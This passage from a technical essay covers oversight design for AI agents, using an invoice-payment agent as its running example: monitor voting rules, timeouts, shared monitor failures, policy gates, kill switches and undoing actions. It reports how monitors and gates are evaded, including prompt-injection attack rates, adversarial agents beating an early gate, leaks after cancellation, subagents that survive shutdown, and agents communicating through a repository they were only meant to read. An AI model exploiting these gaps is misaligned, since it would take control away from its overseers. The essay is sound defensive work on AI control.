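Sah and Stiglitz find that as a committee grows, the required number of approvals should rise, but by less than one for each new member. A company that lets every monitor it adds block payments breaks this rule, because each new monitor raises the required number by one. With five of the overseers above, letting any one of them block a payment would be cheapest only if about 69% of payments were harmful.

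The model assumes that members have equal ability, err independently and do not change their behaviour when the structure changes. An employee who knows that two others will check a payment may look at it less carefully, and all the calculated combined error rates would then be too low.

### When one overseer does not answer

Suppose the company uses the majority rule and one of the three overseers is silent. If the program counts the silence as consent, both remaining overseers must vote to stop the action for it to be stopped. If the program counts the silence as a vote to stop, one more vote is enough.

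| State of the third overseer | Harmful payments missed | Harmless payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Answers normally | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Silent, counted as consent | 19% | 0.25% |
| Silent, counted as a vote to stop | 1% | 9.75% |

Whether silence counts as a stop therefore changes the rate of missed stops by a factor of 19. With the same costs as before, counting silence as a stop is cheaper if more than about one payment in 380 is harmful. Harmful payments are probably that common among $40,000 transfers to new accounts but not among routine transfers, so a company could reasonably use different defaults for the two. As in the off-switch calculation, the case for counting silence as a stop is stronger if overseers are silent more often when a payment is harmful.

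Engineers build defaults for failed controllers into the wiring of safety systems. In the 2oo3 system in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, equipment stays powered while at least two of three controllers' outputs conduct, and loses power when two are off. A controller stuck off therefore counts as a vote to stop, and either of the others can cut the power by switching off, while a controller stuck on counts as a vote to continue, and both of the others must switch off to cut the power.

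Some operators prefer to keep running when an overseer fails. Moore Industries, which sells trip alarms, describes a customer with two level sensors, either of which could shut down a process. The customer did not want a faulty unit to cause a shutdown, so a fault takes that unit out of service and raises an alarm. The process then relies on the other unit until staff repair the faulty one, normally within 72 hours. With two of the overseers in the invoice example, the same choice would raise missed stops from 1% to 10% while one was out. That may be acceptable for three days. The reduced arrangement could run on a lease that expires at the repair deadline, so that it does not become permanent.

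Railways have long used the cautious default. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez describes, staff warned an approaching train by placing small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who heard one go off had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Perez says a similar default, where a loss of power causes a trip, is dominant practice in process plants, though IEC 61511 does not require it.

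The agent program can also hold the payment and ask a substitute overseer. If the substitute is as reliable as the missing overseer, the error rates return to 2.8% and 0.7%, and the delay is the company's only added loss.

### What a timeout can and cannot establish

Before the program can apply any of these defaults, it must decide that an overseer is silent, usually by setting a timer. Suppose the employee who approves payments is unavailable 20% of the time. When available, she answers 70% of requests within ten minutes and 95% within an hour. If she hasn't answered after ten minutes, the chance that she is unavailable is only 45%. After an hour it is 83%. A longer timer is less likely to mistake a slow answer for an absence, but it can't rule out that mistake if some answers take even longer, and waiting leaves less time before the payment deadline.

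Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved a much stronger result about groups of computers that must agree on a yes or a no. They assumed that messages always arrive eventually but may take any length of time, and that the computers have no synchronised clocks. No computer can then tell whether another has died or is only running slowly, and every procedure for reaching agreement can stay undecided for ever if just one computer stops at the wrong moment.

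The proof starts from a situation in which both outcomes are still possible. For any message due for delivery, other messages can always arrive first in an order that leaves both outcomes possible after it is delivered. Repeating the argument produces an endless run in which every message eventually arrives and no participant decides. Fischer and colleagues point out that many systems then in use had a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one delayed participant could make all the others wait.

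Safe gates are still possible under the theorem. A single program that holds a payment until it receives approval does not need agreement from a group, and it can wait indefinitely without sending the payment wrongly. Fischer and colleagues also say that practical solutions exist under stronger assumptions about timing. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, by Chandra and Toueg, instead gives each computer a failure detector, a component that lists the other computers it suspects have crashed and is allowed to be wrong. A timer on an approval request is one such detector.

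The company therefore has to choose the default before the timer starts, because it learns nothing about the payment when the timer runs out. It should also consider late answers. An approval that arrives after 70 minutes can still release a held payment, but a refusal that late may be useless if the default is to send.

### Failures that overseers share

All the voting figures so far assume that overseers fail independently. The widely used beta-factor model relaxes that assumption with one extra number, β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) defines β as the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with others. A failure rate λ then divides into an independent part, (1 - β)λ, and a shared part, βλ.

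Suppose that the three overseers share 10% of their misses. Each still misses 10% of harmful payments, but 1% is now a shared miss, and only the other 9% is independent. Under the any-one rule, the combined rate is about

0.01 + 0.09³ = 1.07%

This is more than ten times the 0.1% for independent overseers. Adding more overseers barely helps, because the shared 1% remains however many there are. The majority rule's miss rate rises much less, from 2.8% to about 3.3%. A majority vote misses 28 times as many harmful payments as a single-veto rule when errors are independent, but only about three times as many when 10% of misses are shared.

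Field data suggest that designers have often underestimated shared failures. After reviewing some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, Hauge and colleagues recommended β values of 11% to 20%, depending on the type of equipment. A 2013 industry handbook had used 5% to 7%. Among emergency and process shutdown valves, 68 of 279 dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed were part of common-cause events. The rates varied considerably, and some installations had no such events for certain types of equipment. For the three overseers, raising β from 5% to 15% would increase missed stops under the any-one rule from about 0.6% to 1.6%.

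These values should not be used for AI monitors, which do not corrode or jam. Two monitors built on the same language model and reading the same email could share most of their misses. At a β of 50%, three overseers under the any-one rule would miss about 5% of harmful payments, still about half as many as one overseer alone. Realistic values must come from experiments that measure how often monitors err on the same cases, and even those values may be too low when an attacker searches for a message that deceives all the monitors. The calculation is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every overseer at once.

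A shared input is especially dangerous when the system under control also uses it. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* describes plants that used the middle reading of three sensors to control a process, and a two-out-of-three (2oo3) vote of the same sensors to shut it down. Suppose two level sensors stick at a normal reading while a tank fills. The middle reading stays normal, so the controller keeps filling the tank. Only one sensor reports a high level, so the vote does not trigger a shutdown. A forged email about a supplier's bank account can likewise mislead an agent and keep its monitors from stopping it, if both rely on the email.

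Independence also depends on how quickly someone finds a failure. The 61508 Association distinguishes between detected failures, undetected failures and failures that remain after an incomplete test. A monitor that always reports "clear" has an undetected failure, which can last until somebody tests the monitor with a harmful example. If such a fault occurs about once in 1,000 days and staff test every 100 days, each fault goes unnoticed for about 50 days on average, so the monitor is broken roughly 5% of the time. Weekly tests reduce this to about 0.35%. Testing similar monitors on different days can also reveal a shared fault sooner, as long as staff check the other monitors when one fails a test.

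### Is a single veto worth its needless stops?

A single veto has the fewest missed stops in every comparison above, and it works when only one overseer recognises the danger. But with 1,000 payments a month, one of them fraudulent, it would hold about 143 genuine payments for every fraud. People who have to deal with that many false alarms may bypass the gate.

If staff switch off all three overseers for just 2.7% of harmful payments, a single veto misses as many harmful payments as a majority vote that nobody bypasses. If they leave one overseer running, it does so only when they bypass the other two for about 27% of harmful payments. Removing every check is therefore far more damaging than falling back to a reduced check, so a company that expects some bypassing should provide one for staff to use.

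Perez gives several examples of how needless stops, or the fear of them, weaken a safeguard. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and injure riders. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. At a DuPont chemical plant in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a common, long-standing problem with condensate. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, whose release killed four workers. These cases make the objection credible, but they don't show how often people would bypass a payment gate.

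The objection is weaker when a needless stop costs little. If holding a payment for a few minutes costs $5, Sah and Stiglitz's condition favours a single veto over a majority rule once about one payment in 1,600 is harmful, compared with one in 41 when the hold costs $200. A sensible design would let any one overseer impose a short hold on a narrow class of irreversible actions, and require more overseers to agree to a longer or more disruptive stop. This does not help if nobody is available to review the hold until Monday.

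Passenger alarms on trains follow a similar division. According to Perez, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, where stopping could strand passengers in a tunnel, the alarm alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. This limits the damage from misuse, which is common. One British operator recorded 219 deliberate activations in a year. Passengers also need to know that someone has received their alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

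## Gates that hold an action until it is permitted

A vote to stop a payment has no effect unless some component then blocks the payment. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, tested agents that review their own plans for safety before acting. By default, the agent program logged the reviewer's warning and carried out the plan anyway, and attacks succeeded in 48.3% of runs. When Wang kept the same reviewer but changed the program so that a warning ended the run, the rate fell to 10.8%, and the program wrongly ended 1.6% of harmless tasks.

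### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard design for a component that can refuse since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor stands between an untrusted program and the resources it wants to use, and decides on each request. It has to meet three requirements:

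- every request passes through it;
- the program it controls cannot alter it;
- it is small enough for people to verify.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to AI agents in a system called FORGE. FORGE treats the language model as untrusted and guarantees that a forbidden action never runs, provided that every relevant action goes through the monitor and the monitor receives accurate facts about events and identities. A tool that runs on the model provider's servers would fall outside the guarantee.

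The size requirement is difficult to meet for an agent that can run arbitrary commands. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) implements its policy checker in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It proves, for example, that adding a permissive rule never overrides a refusal. However, the proofs apply to a simplified description of each command. Much more software, including the operating system, has to produce that description correctly, and the team tested this software instead of proving it correct. An adversarial agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third.

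### The invoice payment at the gate

A gate compares a request with a policy, a set of rules that a computer can evaluate. One rule for the invoice agent might read as follows, with an invented threshold of $10,000:

```
before pay(supplier, account, amount):

    if the supplier's records or the monitor's result is unavailable:
        CANNOT DECIDE
    if the monitor reports probable fraud:
        BLOCK
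    if the account is already on file, or the amount is under $10,000:
        ALLOW
    if a named employee approved this supplier, account and amount:
        ALLOW
    otherwise:
        ASK A PERSON
```

The agent requests a $40,000 payment to the new account while the monitor is offline. The gate returns "cannot decide", and the program holds the payment and alerts whoever can restore the monitor. If the monitor comes back and reports nothing wrong, the gate reruns the whole rule. Because the account is new, the amount is large and there is no approval, the gate sends the request to the employee. If she approves, the program repeats the check and sends the payment. If someone changes the account number before that last check, her approval no longer matches the payment, and the gate requests approval again.

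"Ask a person" and "cannot decide" are separate verdicts because they need different responses. The employee can find out whether the change of bank is genuine, but she can't repair a monitor.

Research systems use similar verdicts. FORGE blocks an action if any rule forbids it, allows it if a rule permits it and none forbids it, and otherwise applies the operator's chosen default. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: satisfied, violated, presumably satisfied and presumably violated. The "presumable" verdicts come from checks that only estimate, such as searching free text for suspicious words. The system always blocks a definite violation, and the operator chooses whether it blocks a presumed one or passes it to a person.

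In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built simpler gates for an airline's customer-service agent. Each is a short function that reads the proposed request and the database, then allows the request or rejects it with a reason. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the written policy forbids. As a result, 78% of a small model's failures left the database in the wrong state without producing an error message.

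A gate enforces a rule as written, including any mistakes in it. In an audit by Reddy and colleagues, a gate for cancellations blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while a gate for baggage changes blocked 42, only two of them correctly. Translating ordinary language into formal rules is a likely source of such errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal language. The output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Payment rules may be easier to translate, and GPT-4o is an old model, but a policy can load without errors and still be wrong. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require that any translated policy be validated before use.

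### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

The rule above allows any payment under $10,000 to a new account, so five payments of $8,000 would all pass. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) gives the example of a gate that prevents this by keeping a running total for each recipient and blocking any transfer that would take the day's total over a limit. With a limit of $10,000, it would allow the first $8,000 payment and block the second.

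Other combinations depend on what the earlier steps did. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a confidential list of servers into the report file, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical and the policy permits copying, so a gate that checks one command at a time has no basis for refusing the second upload. Tether labels each file. Copying the list into the report changes the report's label to "sensitive", so the gate refuses the second upload.

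Tether first runs a command on a temporary copy of the file system to find out what it does, and holds any network request. It makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits all of them. If Tether can't tell whether information moved between two files, it assumes so.

FORGE keeps a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. A rule can use this graph to forbid an external email that depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file, while allowing one that depends on neither. In the invoice case, the graph could show that the account number came from an email and not from the company's records.

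Kekatos and colleagues describe a longer chain of actions in a simulated medical evacuation. The agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo description to mention ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. Each step is acceptable alone, but an aircraft under medical protection may not carry ammunition. The gate can detect the violation only by combining the aircraft's location, its history and the text of the cargo description.

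A gate that examined one call at a time missed six of nine attacks and refused three of nine legitimate sequences. The combined gate made no errors on these sequences or on 400 randomised scenarios in each of two domains. But the team designed the attacks around its own rules, so the error rate against unfamiliar attacks could be much higher.

### What a gate can and cannot enforce

Ray considers a gate that must decide before an irreversible action, never let a forbidden sequence of actions through and never interfere with a permitted one. A policy is the set of sequences it permits. It is a safety property if every forbidden sequence has a finite beginning that no later actions can turn into a permitted sequence. Ray proves that the gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can tell from its records whether the next action would complete such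 a beginning.

A gate can enforce a daily payment limit, because the payment that exceeds the limit is the violation. It can also enforce "send nothing after the user withdraws access". It cannot enforce "a confirmation must eventually follow every payment". If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may interrupt a sequence in which the confirmation would have come. A company could replace this rule with an enforceable one, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", though the last payment might still go unconfirmed.

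Policies also cannot always be checked in advance. If rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether either is at zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it will ever block anything. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so the question is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will halt. Ray shows that the question can be answered, though perhaps slowly, for a restricted language in which counters only go up and rules compare each one with a fixed limit. That language can still express daily limits and withdrawal of access.

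These results assume that the gate can establish the facts it needs. Enforcing a rule against emailing personal data requires judging whether the text contains any, and a model will sometimes judge wrongly. For any given rate of missed violations, the information available to the gate sets a minimum rate of needless blocks. The designer can choose how to balance the two kinds of error or give the gate better information, such as the result of a phone call to the supplier.

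A designer can also use a sample of known violations to set the model's threshold so that the expected rate of misses stays below a target. Ray tried this with 23 models on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. With a 5% target, the procedure set every model to block everything.

The small sample helps to explain the 5% result. The standard method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1) from *n* violations. Each half of the data contained 17 or 18 violations, so even a perfect judge could not have been certified below about 5.3%. Longer tasks need far more data. To keep the chance of a missed violation below 5% over 20 actions, the method sets a target of 0.25% per action, which requires at least 399 violations. The method also assumes that future violations will resemble the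 sample, but an attacker has reason to make them different.

### Harm prevented, tasks lost and time added

The table gives results from tests of these gates. AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other material can redirect an agent. A dash means the main results give no figure.

| Test | Harmful outcomes, without and with the gate | Tasks completed, without and with the gate | Time, without and with the gate |
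|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues, airline customer service | – | 74.7%, 81.5% | 67.1 s, 70.7 s |
| Palumbo and colleagues, drug-safety research | 40, 0 unauthorised requests for data | 15 of 15, 15 of 15 | 59.4 s, 67.3 s |
| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo | 14.1%, 0.9% of attacks succeeded | 83.7%, 62.5% | 5.9 s, 7.7 s |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline customer service | – | 29.6%, 42.0% | – |
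| Kekatos and colleagues, medical evacuation | 77%, 0% of runs broke a rule | 100%, 85% | About 5 microseconds added per event |
| Ray, AgentDojo, stricter gate | 4.7%, 0.4% of attacks succeeded | 25.4%, 18.0% | – |

The checks take almost no time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's monitor typically reached a decision in 0.19 milliseconds. Tether is slower because it traces everything a command does. Blocked agents often need extra model calls to find another approach, and these account for part of the added time. If the gate has to ask a person, a ten-minute wait for an answer would add far more delay than the checks or the extra calls.

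Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents. It blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs. On the same recordings, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. When auto mode was given Tether's policy in writing, it caught 89.2% of attacks and wrongly blocked 3.5% of harmless runs.

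Tether's perfect score excludes attacks that depend on the meaning of what an agent writes, and between 20% and 30% of runs in the two benchmarks required judging that meaning. The team also refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so Tether might do worse on new tasks. And if only one run in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7% would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack stopped.

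### The objection that blocking ruins usefulness

Some of these results support the objection that gates make agents much less useful. Ray's stricter gate blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls. In the AgentDojo test by Palumbo and colleagues, one policy refused consequential actions once untrusted content had entered the agent's context, and the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. This policy would stop most of an invoice agent's work, because the agent has to read suppliers' emails. The policy in the table instead checks where the details of each request came from. With that policy, the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 0.6% under the first policy.

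Dantas and colleagues describe a study with a more discouraging result. The safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they turned to other unsafe actions. The review calls this the "verifier tax" and notes that it rests on a single study. The 5% figure also doesn't measure how many safe, correct completions the safeguard prevented, since an agent that mostly proposes unsafe actions may have had few without it.

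Other gates raised task success. When Reddy and colleagues repeated their airline test with three times as many runs, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain as in the original test. In the original, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on tasks where a gate blocked something, and changed little on the others. The benchmark counts a task as failed if the database ends up wrong, so one forbidden cancellation can make the task fail. A refusal prevents that mistake, and the stated reason may help the agent find a permitted alternative.

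GPT-5.2, a stronger model, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers did not repeat that test. Gates did not improve results in a retail version, where the tools already reject forbidden requests. FORGE's results also varied by model. In the airline test, GPT-5.2's score rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

A safeguard can also offer a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues report that a system called Agent-C does this while the model is still writing its request. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

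Counting every completed task as a benefit also exaggerates how much a gate reduces an agent's usefulness. In the evacuation test, the agent without a gate delivered every casualty record but followed the rules in only 23% of runs. With the gate, it delivered the record within the rules in 85% of runs, and the remaining runs had no permitted destination. The agent was a simple program that read the reason for each refusal and tried the next option. Language models may recover less well from refusals. In a much smaller test with Llama 3.2 3B, the gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per run even when nobody was attacking the agent.

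The objection is convincing against broad rules and unreliable judges, but much weaker against precise rules for a few consequential actions. Testing a gate properly requires live runs, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. When Ray ran the same tasks with and without a more lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 succeeded only with it. Tether's replayed recordings can't show these effects.

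### When the gate itself fails

None of the main evaluations deliberately crashed a gate or gave it an outdated policy, though some of the designs specify what happens in certain failures.

| System | Gate crashes | Gate is too slow | Information is missing | Policy is outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palumbo and colleagues | Not tested | Action waits for the event graph to catch up | Unknown facts count as false, and a default applies if no rule does | Not tested |
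| Sistla and colleagues | Not tested | Scored as if the action went ahead | Policy can block operations that Tether cannot track | Not tested |
| Reddy and colleagues | Action goes ahead if the gate's code raises an error | Not tested | Not tested separately | Not tested |
| Kekatos and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown facts count as false, and uncertain cases can go to a person | Not tested, but each check uses the current state of the network |

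Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open so that bugs in their gates would not block legitimate requests. This is reasonable in a simulated airline but would be a poor choice for a $40,000 transfer. Unusual requests are probably more likely than routine ones both to trigger a bug and to be harmful. Tether's scoring rule did not affect its result, because the only attack run that timed out did so after Tether had blocked the attack.

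FORGE's wait prevents decisions based on an incomplete history, but a company would need to add a deadline and someone to alert. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that when parts of a program run at the same time, the graph can be incomplete without the gate detecting it.

Treating an unknown fact as false can cause either a missed stop or a needless one, depending on how the rule is worded. "Block the payment if the account is on the fraud list" lets the payment through if the list fails to load. "Allow the payment only if someone has verified the account" holds the payment if the verification record is missing. Only the second rule remains cautious when data is missing, because it requires evidence of safety. The pseudocode above avoids the problem by first checking that the information is available.

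An outdated policy is harder to notice because the gate still responds promptly. If the company removes a supplier at noon but the gate still uses the morning's list, the gate will keep permitting payments to that supplier. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a rule compiled for a network's original connections stops being valid once a new connection opens. A company could give each copy of its policy an expiry time, so that the gate returns "cannot decide" if nobody renews the copy before then.

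### Failing closed, failing open or permitting less

During an outage, the agent could continue with a reduced set of permitted actions instead of sending everything or holding everything. Suppose a gate is down for so long that 100 payments would miss their deadlines if held. Of these, 98 are payments of $1,000 to established accounts, each with a one in 10,000 chance of fraud. The other two are payments of $40,000 to new accounts, each with a one in 20 chance of fraud. As before, a late payment costs $200, and all the figures are invented.

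| Response to the outage | What the agent can do | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Send all 100 payments | About $4,000 |
| Fail closed | Send none | About $20,000 |
| Reduced set | Send the 98 routine payments and hold the other two | About $410 |

Failing closed is right for the two large payments, but doing so for all 100 costs more than the fraud it prevents. The reduced set works best here because most of the risk is in a small group of payments that the program can identify from the amount and the account alone.

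The closest tested equivalent is a restrictive policy for Tether that forbids background processes and database access, which Tether cannot track in detail. Sistla and colleagues found that this policy could block, or ask the user about, a further 36.3% of runs in one benchmark and 71.5% in the other. A reduced set of permitted actions could therefore stop much of an agent's work if the set is based only on what the gate can track. The researchers did not test switching to such a policy during an outage.

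A crashed gate cannot enforce even a reduced set of permitted payments. The restriction has to sit in a component that does not fail with the gate, such as a limit the bank places on the agent's key.

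## Halting an action under way and stopping when supervision is lost

A gate has to act before the program sends a payment. If an employee discovers the fraud a minute later, somebody has to stop an agent that is already running, and the stop controls in common agent software are less reliable than their names suggest. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Small test programs, run without a language model, recorded whether an action took effect after a pause, rejection, cancellation or timeout. In all six frameworks, some actions still took effect.

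Five of the frameworks can pause for approval before a sensitive action, and all five had what Khan calls a sibling leak. Suppose the invoice agent requests two actions in the same step: a $40,000 payment, which needs approval, and an email confirming the new account. The program holds the payment but sends the email while the employee is still deciding. In live tests with language models, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked this way. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so they did not trigger the fault.

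After a cancellation or timeout, the program reported that a tool had stopped, but the tool then finished its work. Khan's remedy is an external gate that also rejects late requests from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't recall an order that the bank has already received.

### Six places to halt a running agent

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent. None of them stops everything.

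| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt there stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | New output | Requests the model has already made |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The company using the agent | Use of that tool, such as the bank connection | Retries, or the same task by another route |
| The agent program's server | That company or its cloud provider | The program | Orders already at the bank, and a new copy of the program elsewhere |
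| The model's servers | Model provider | Answers to the program's requests | The program and any tool calls under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Computing by anyone denied access to them | Chips that customers already have, because export controls cover buying them, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything on that equipment | Effects elsewhere, and the sudden cut may corrupt the logs |

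The invoice company controls the tool interfaces and perhaps the program's server. To stop a single payment, it is best to cut the bank connection, because that affects nobody else. A halt at the model's servers could interrupt every customer who uses them. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, write that most levels offer both narrow and broad stops, such as disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. They advise officials to look for the least disruptive stop that will end the incident, then find out who controls it and how to verify that it worked.

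The list may also be incomplete. Perez adds a seventh place after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared software repository they were only supposed to read. Cutting off that repository would have been another way to intervene.

### An order of steps for the invoice agent

Suppose an employee learns that the supplier's email was forged. The agent has sent the $40,000 order, but the bank has not yet accepted it. Two more payments to the same account are waiting in a queue, and a subagent, a second agent started by the first, is preparing others. A reasonable order would be:

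1. Block new payments at the gate, and stop the program from starting tasks or subagents or issuing credentials.
2. Ask the bank to cancel the order, using a key that the agent does not hold.
3. Copy the queue and the logs to storage that the agent cannot change.
4. Remove the queued payments, automatic retries and scheduled jobs.
5. Stop the agent and its subagents.
6. Revoke the agent's bank key and every credential derived from it.
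7. Check with the bank and every other service that nothing is still waiting to run.

The company saves the logs before the shutdown because the shutdown could destroy them. It revokes the key late because it has to cancel the order before the bank accepts it and may need the same key to do so. But if a criminal is using the key directly, the gate offers no protection and the company should revoke the key at once.

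Subagents are easy to miss when stopping an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that a main agent pass a shutdown on to its subagents, that every subagent have a time limit, and that the platform cap their number. The time limit is the most dependable of these because it works even if the main agent has crashed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" that invalidates everything derived from the original permission, including subagents' credentials. It also records when someone ordered the stop and when the agent actually stopped. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute could take up to 40 more in a two-minute gap between those times.

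The final check needs its own evidence because the usual signals are not enough, as Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. A cancellation receipt shows that a service accepted or attempted the cancellation, the end of a process shows that one program ended, and a revoked token shows that its issuer no longer accepts it. In their example, a controller has all three signals, but a message is already queued and a remote worker still completes the action.

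In the proposed solution, every service that can carry out an action installs a "fence", which refuses new requests that rely on the withdrawn permission. The services must also account for messages passing between them, because two services can each correctly report an empty queue while a message is in transit between them. The result is "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell", and a timeout never counts as success. In a small set of tests, a late action got through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that withdrew the permission without a fence. It was blocked in both runs that withdrew the permission and installed a fence.

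Zhu and Wang also warn against stopping too much. If the subagent works for another department under a separate permission, the company should withdraw only the permission that came from the invoice agent.

A company can find many of these problems in advance. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends testing a stop at each phase of a run: before a request goes out, while an approval is pending, while a tool is running and while the agent waits to retry. It also recommends repeating some of these tests thirty times, because certain faults depend on exact timing. One of its own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause remains unknown.

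### Immediate and controlled stops

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The agent equivalents in this table are analogies and not part of the standard.

| Category | What happens to a machine | Equivalent for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | An operator kills the program |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | The program finishes or cancels its current step, records the result and exits |
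| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The program holds all its requests but keeps running |

An immediate stop can do damage if it interrupts a change halfway. For example, the agent might delete a supplier's old record and never write the new one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in an analysis of how an AI company could lose control of an internal coding agent. A killed program may also leave shared files locked.

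A controlled stop avoids some of this damage but depends on the program to carry it out. Carlucci and colleagues note that an unresponsive program can delay its own shutdown indefinitely. The usual solution is to allow perhaps ten seconds for a controlled stop, then force one. An agent taking 20 actions a minute could take three more in that time, so the gate should first block everything except cleanup steps.

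Even a forced stop may be incomplete. Carlucci and colleagues list child processes that survive their parent, cached credentials that still work after a policy change, and commands that reach the wrong copy of an agent. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a program that leaves its command running and its lock in place if it is killed at a particular moment during start-up.

### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

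If the operator kills the program after it sends the order but before the bank replies, the payment's status is unknown, so it is not in a safe state. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that even an error from a web service doesn't prove that the request had no effect. The bank may have accepted the order before the connection failed.

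The program should therefore ask the bank about the order by its reference number and hold the payment until it gets an answer. Sending the order again is safe only if the bank recognises duplicates, however well the company records its own requests.

Restarts make duplicates more likely. Khan found that when a paused run resumed, both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph could repeat an action taken before the pause. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, also identifies duplicated irreversible actions as a risk. Only 27 of the 435 works it coded offered any way to roll back a change.

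### Undoing an action and delaying its effect

Database engineers have a standard method for undoing long tasks, called a saga. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga divides a task into smaller transactions and pairs each with a compensating action that can reverse it. If the invoice agent updates the supplier's record, marks the invoice as paid and then fails to send the money, the program would mark the invoice as unpaid and restore the old record.

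Some actions can't be reversed this way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* sorts actions by whether a system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group. A bookkeeping entry belongs in the first group and an email in the last. A bank transfer probably belongs in the middle group, since the company may recover some of the money.

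*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. A program can always roll back the agent's knowledge by cutting text from the model's context, but it can reverse the changes only in part. Rolling back only the knowledge would be dangerous, because an agent with no record of a payment it had already sent might send it again.

A compensating action is itself a new action, so it needs a working credential. If the company has revoked the agent's credential, someone has to run the action under a different one. The action can also go wrong, and Carlucci and colleagues warn that a correction may add to the damage. Developers should therefore define these actions in advance. RAC criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model during recovery, when the model may invent details.

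It is often better to postpone the irreversible step. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between an instruction and its final effect for certain actions. A bank would hold a transfer before settlement, for example, and a deleted file would stay recoverable. The benefit of a delay depends on how large and how likely the loss is. Suppose that staff catch 80% of frauds during a one-day hold. For a $40,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud, the hold prevents an expected loss of $1,600 and costs at most a $200 late fee. For a $1,000 payment with a one in 10,000 chance of fraud, it prevents an expected loss of eight cents. Perez limits the proposal to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

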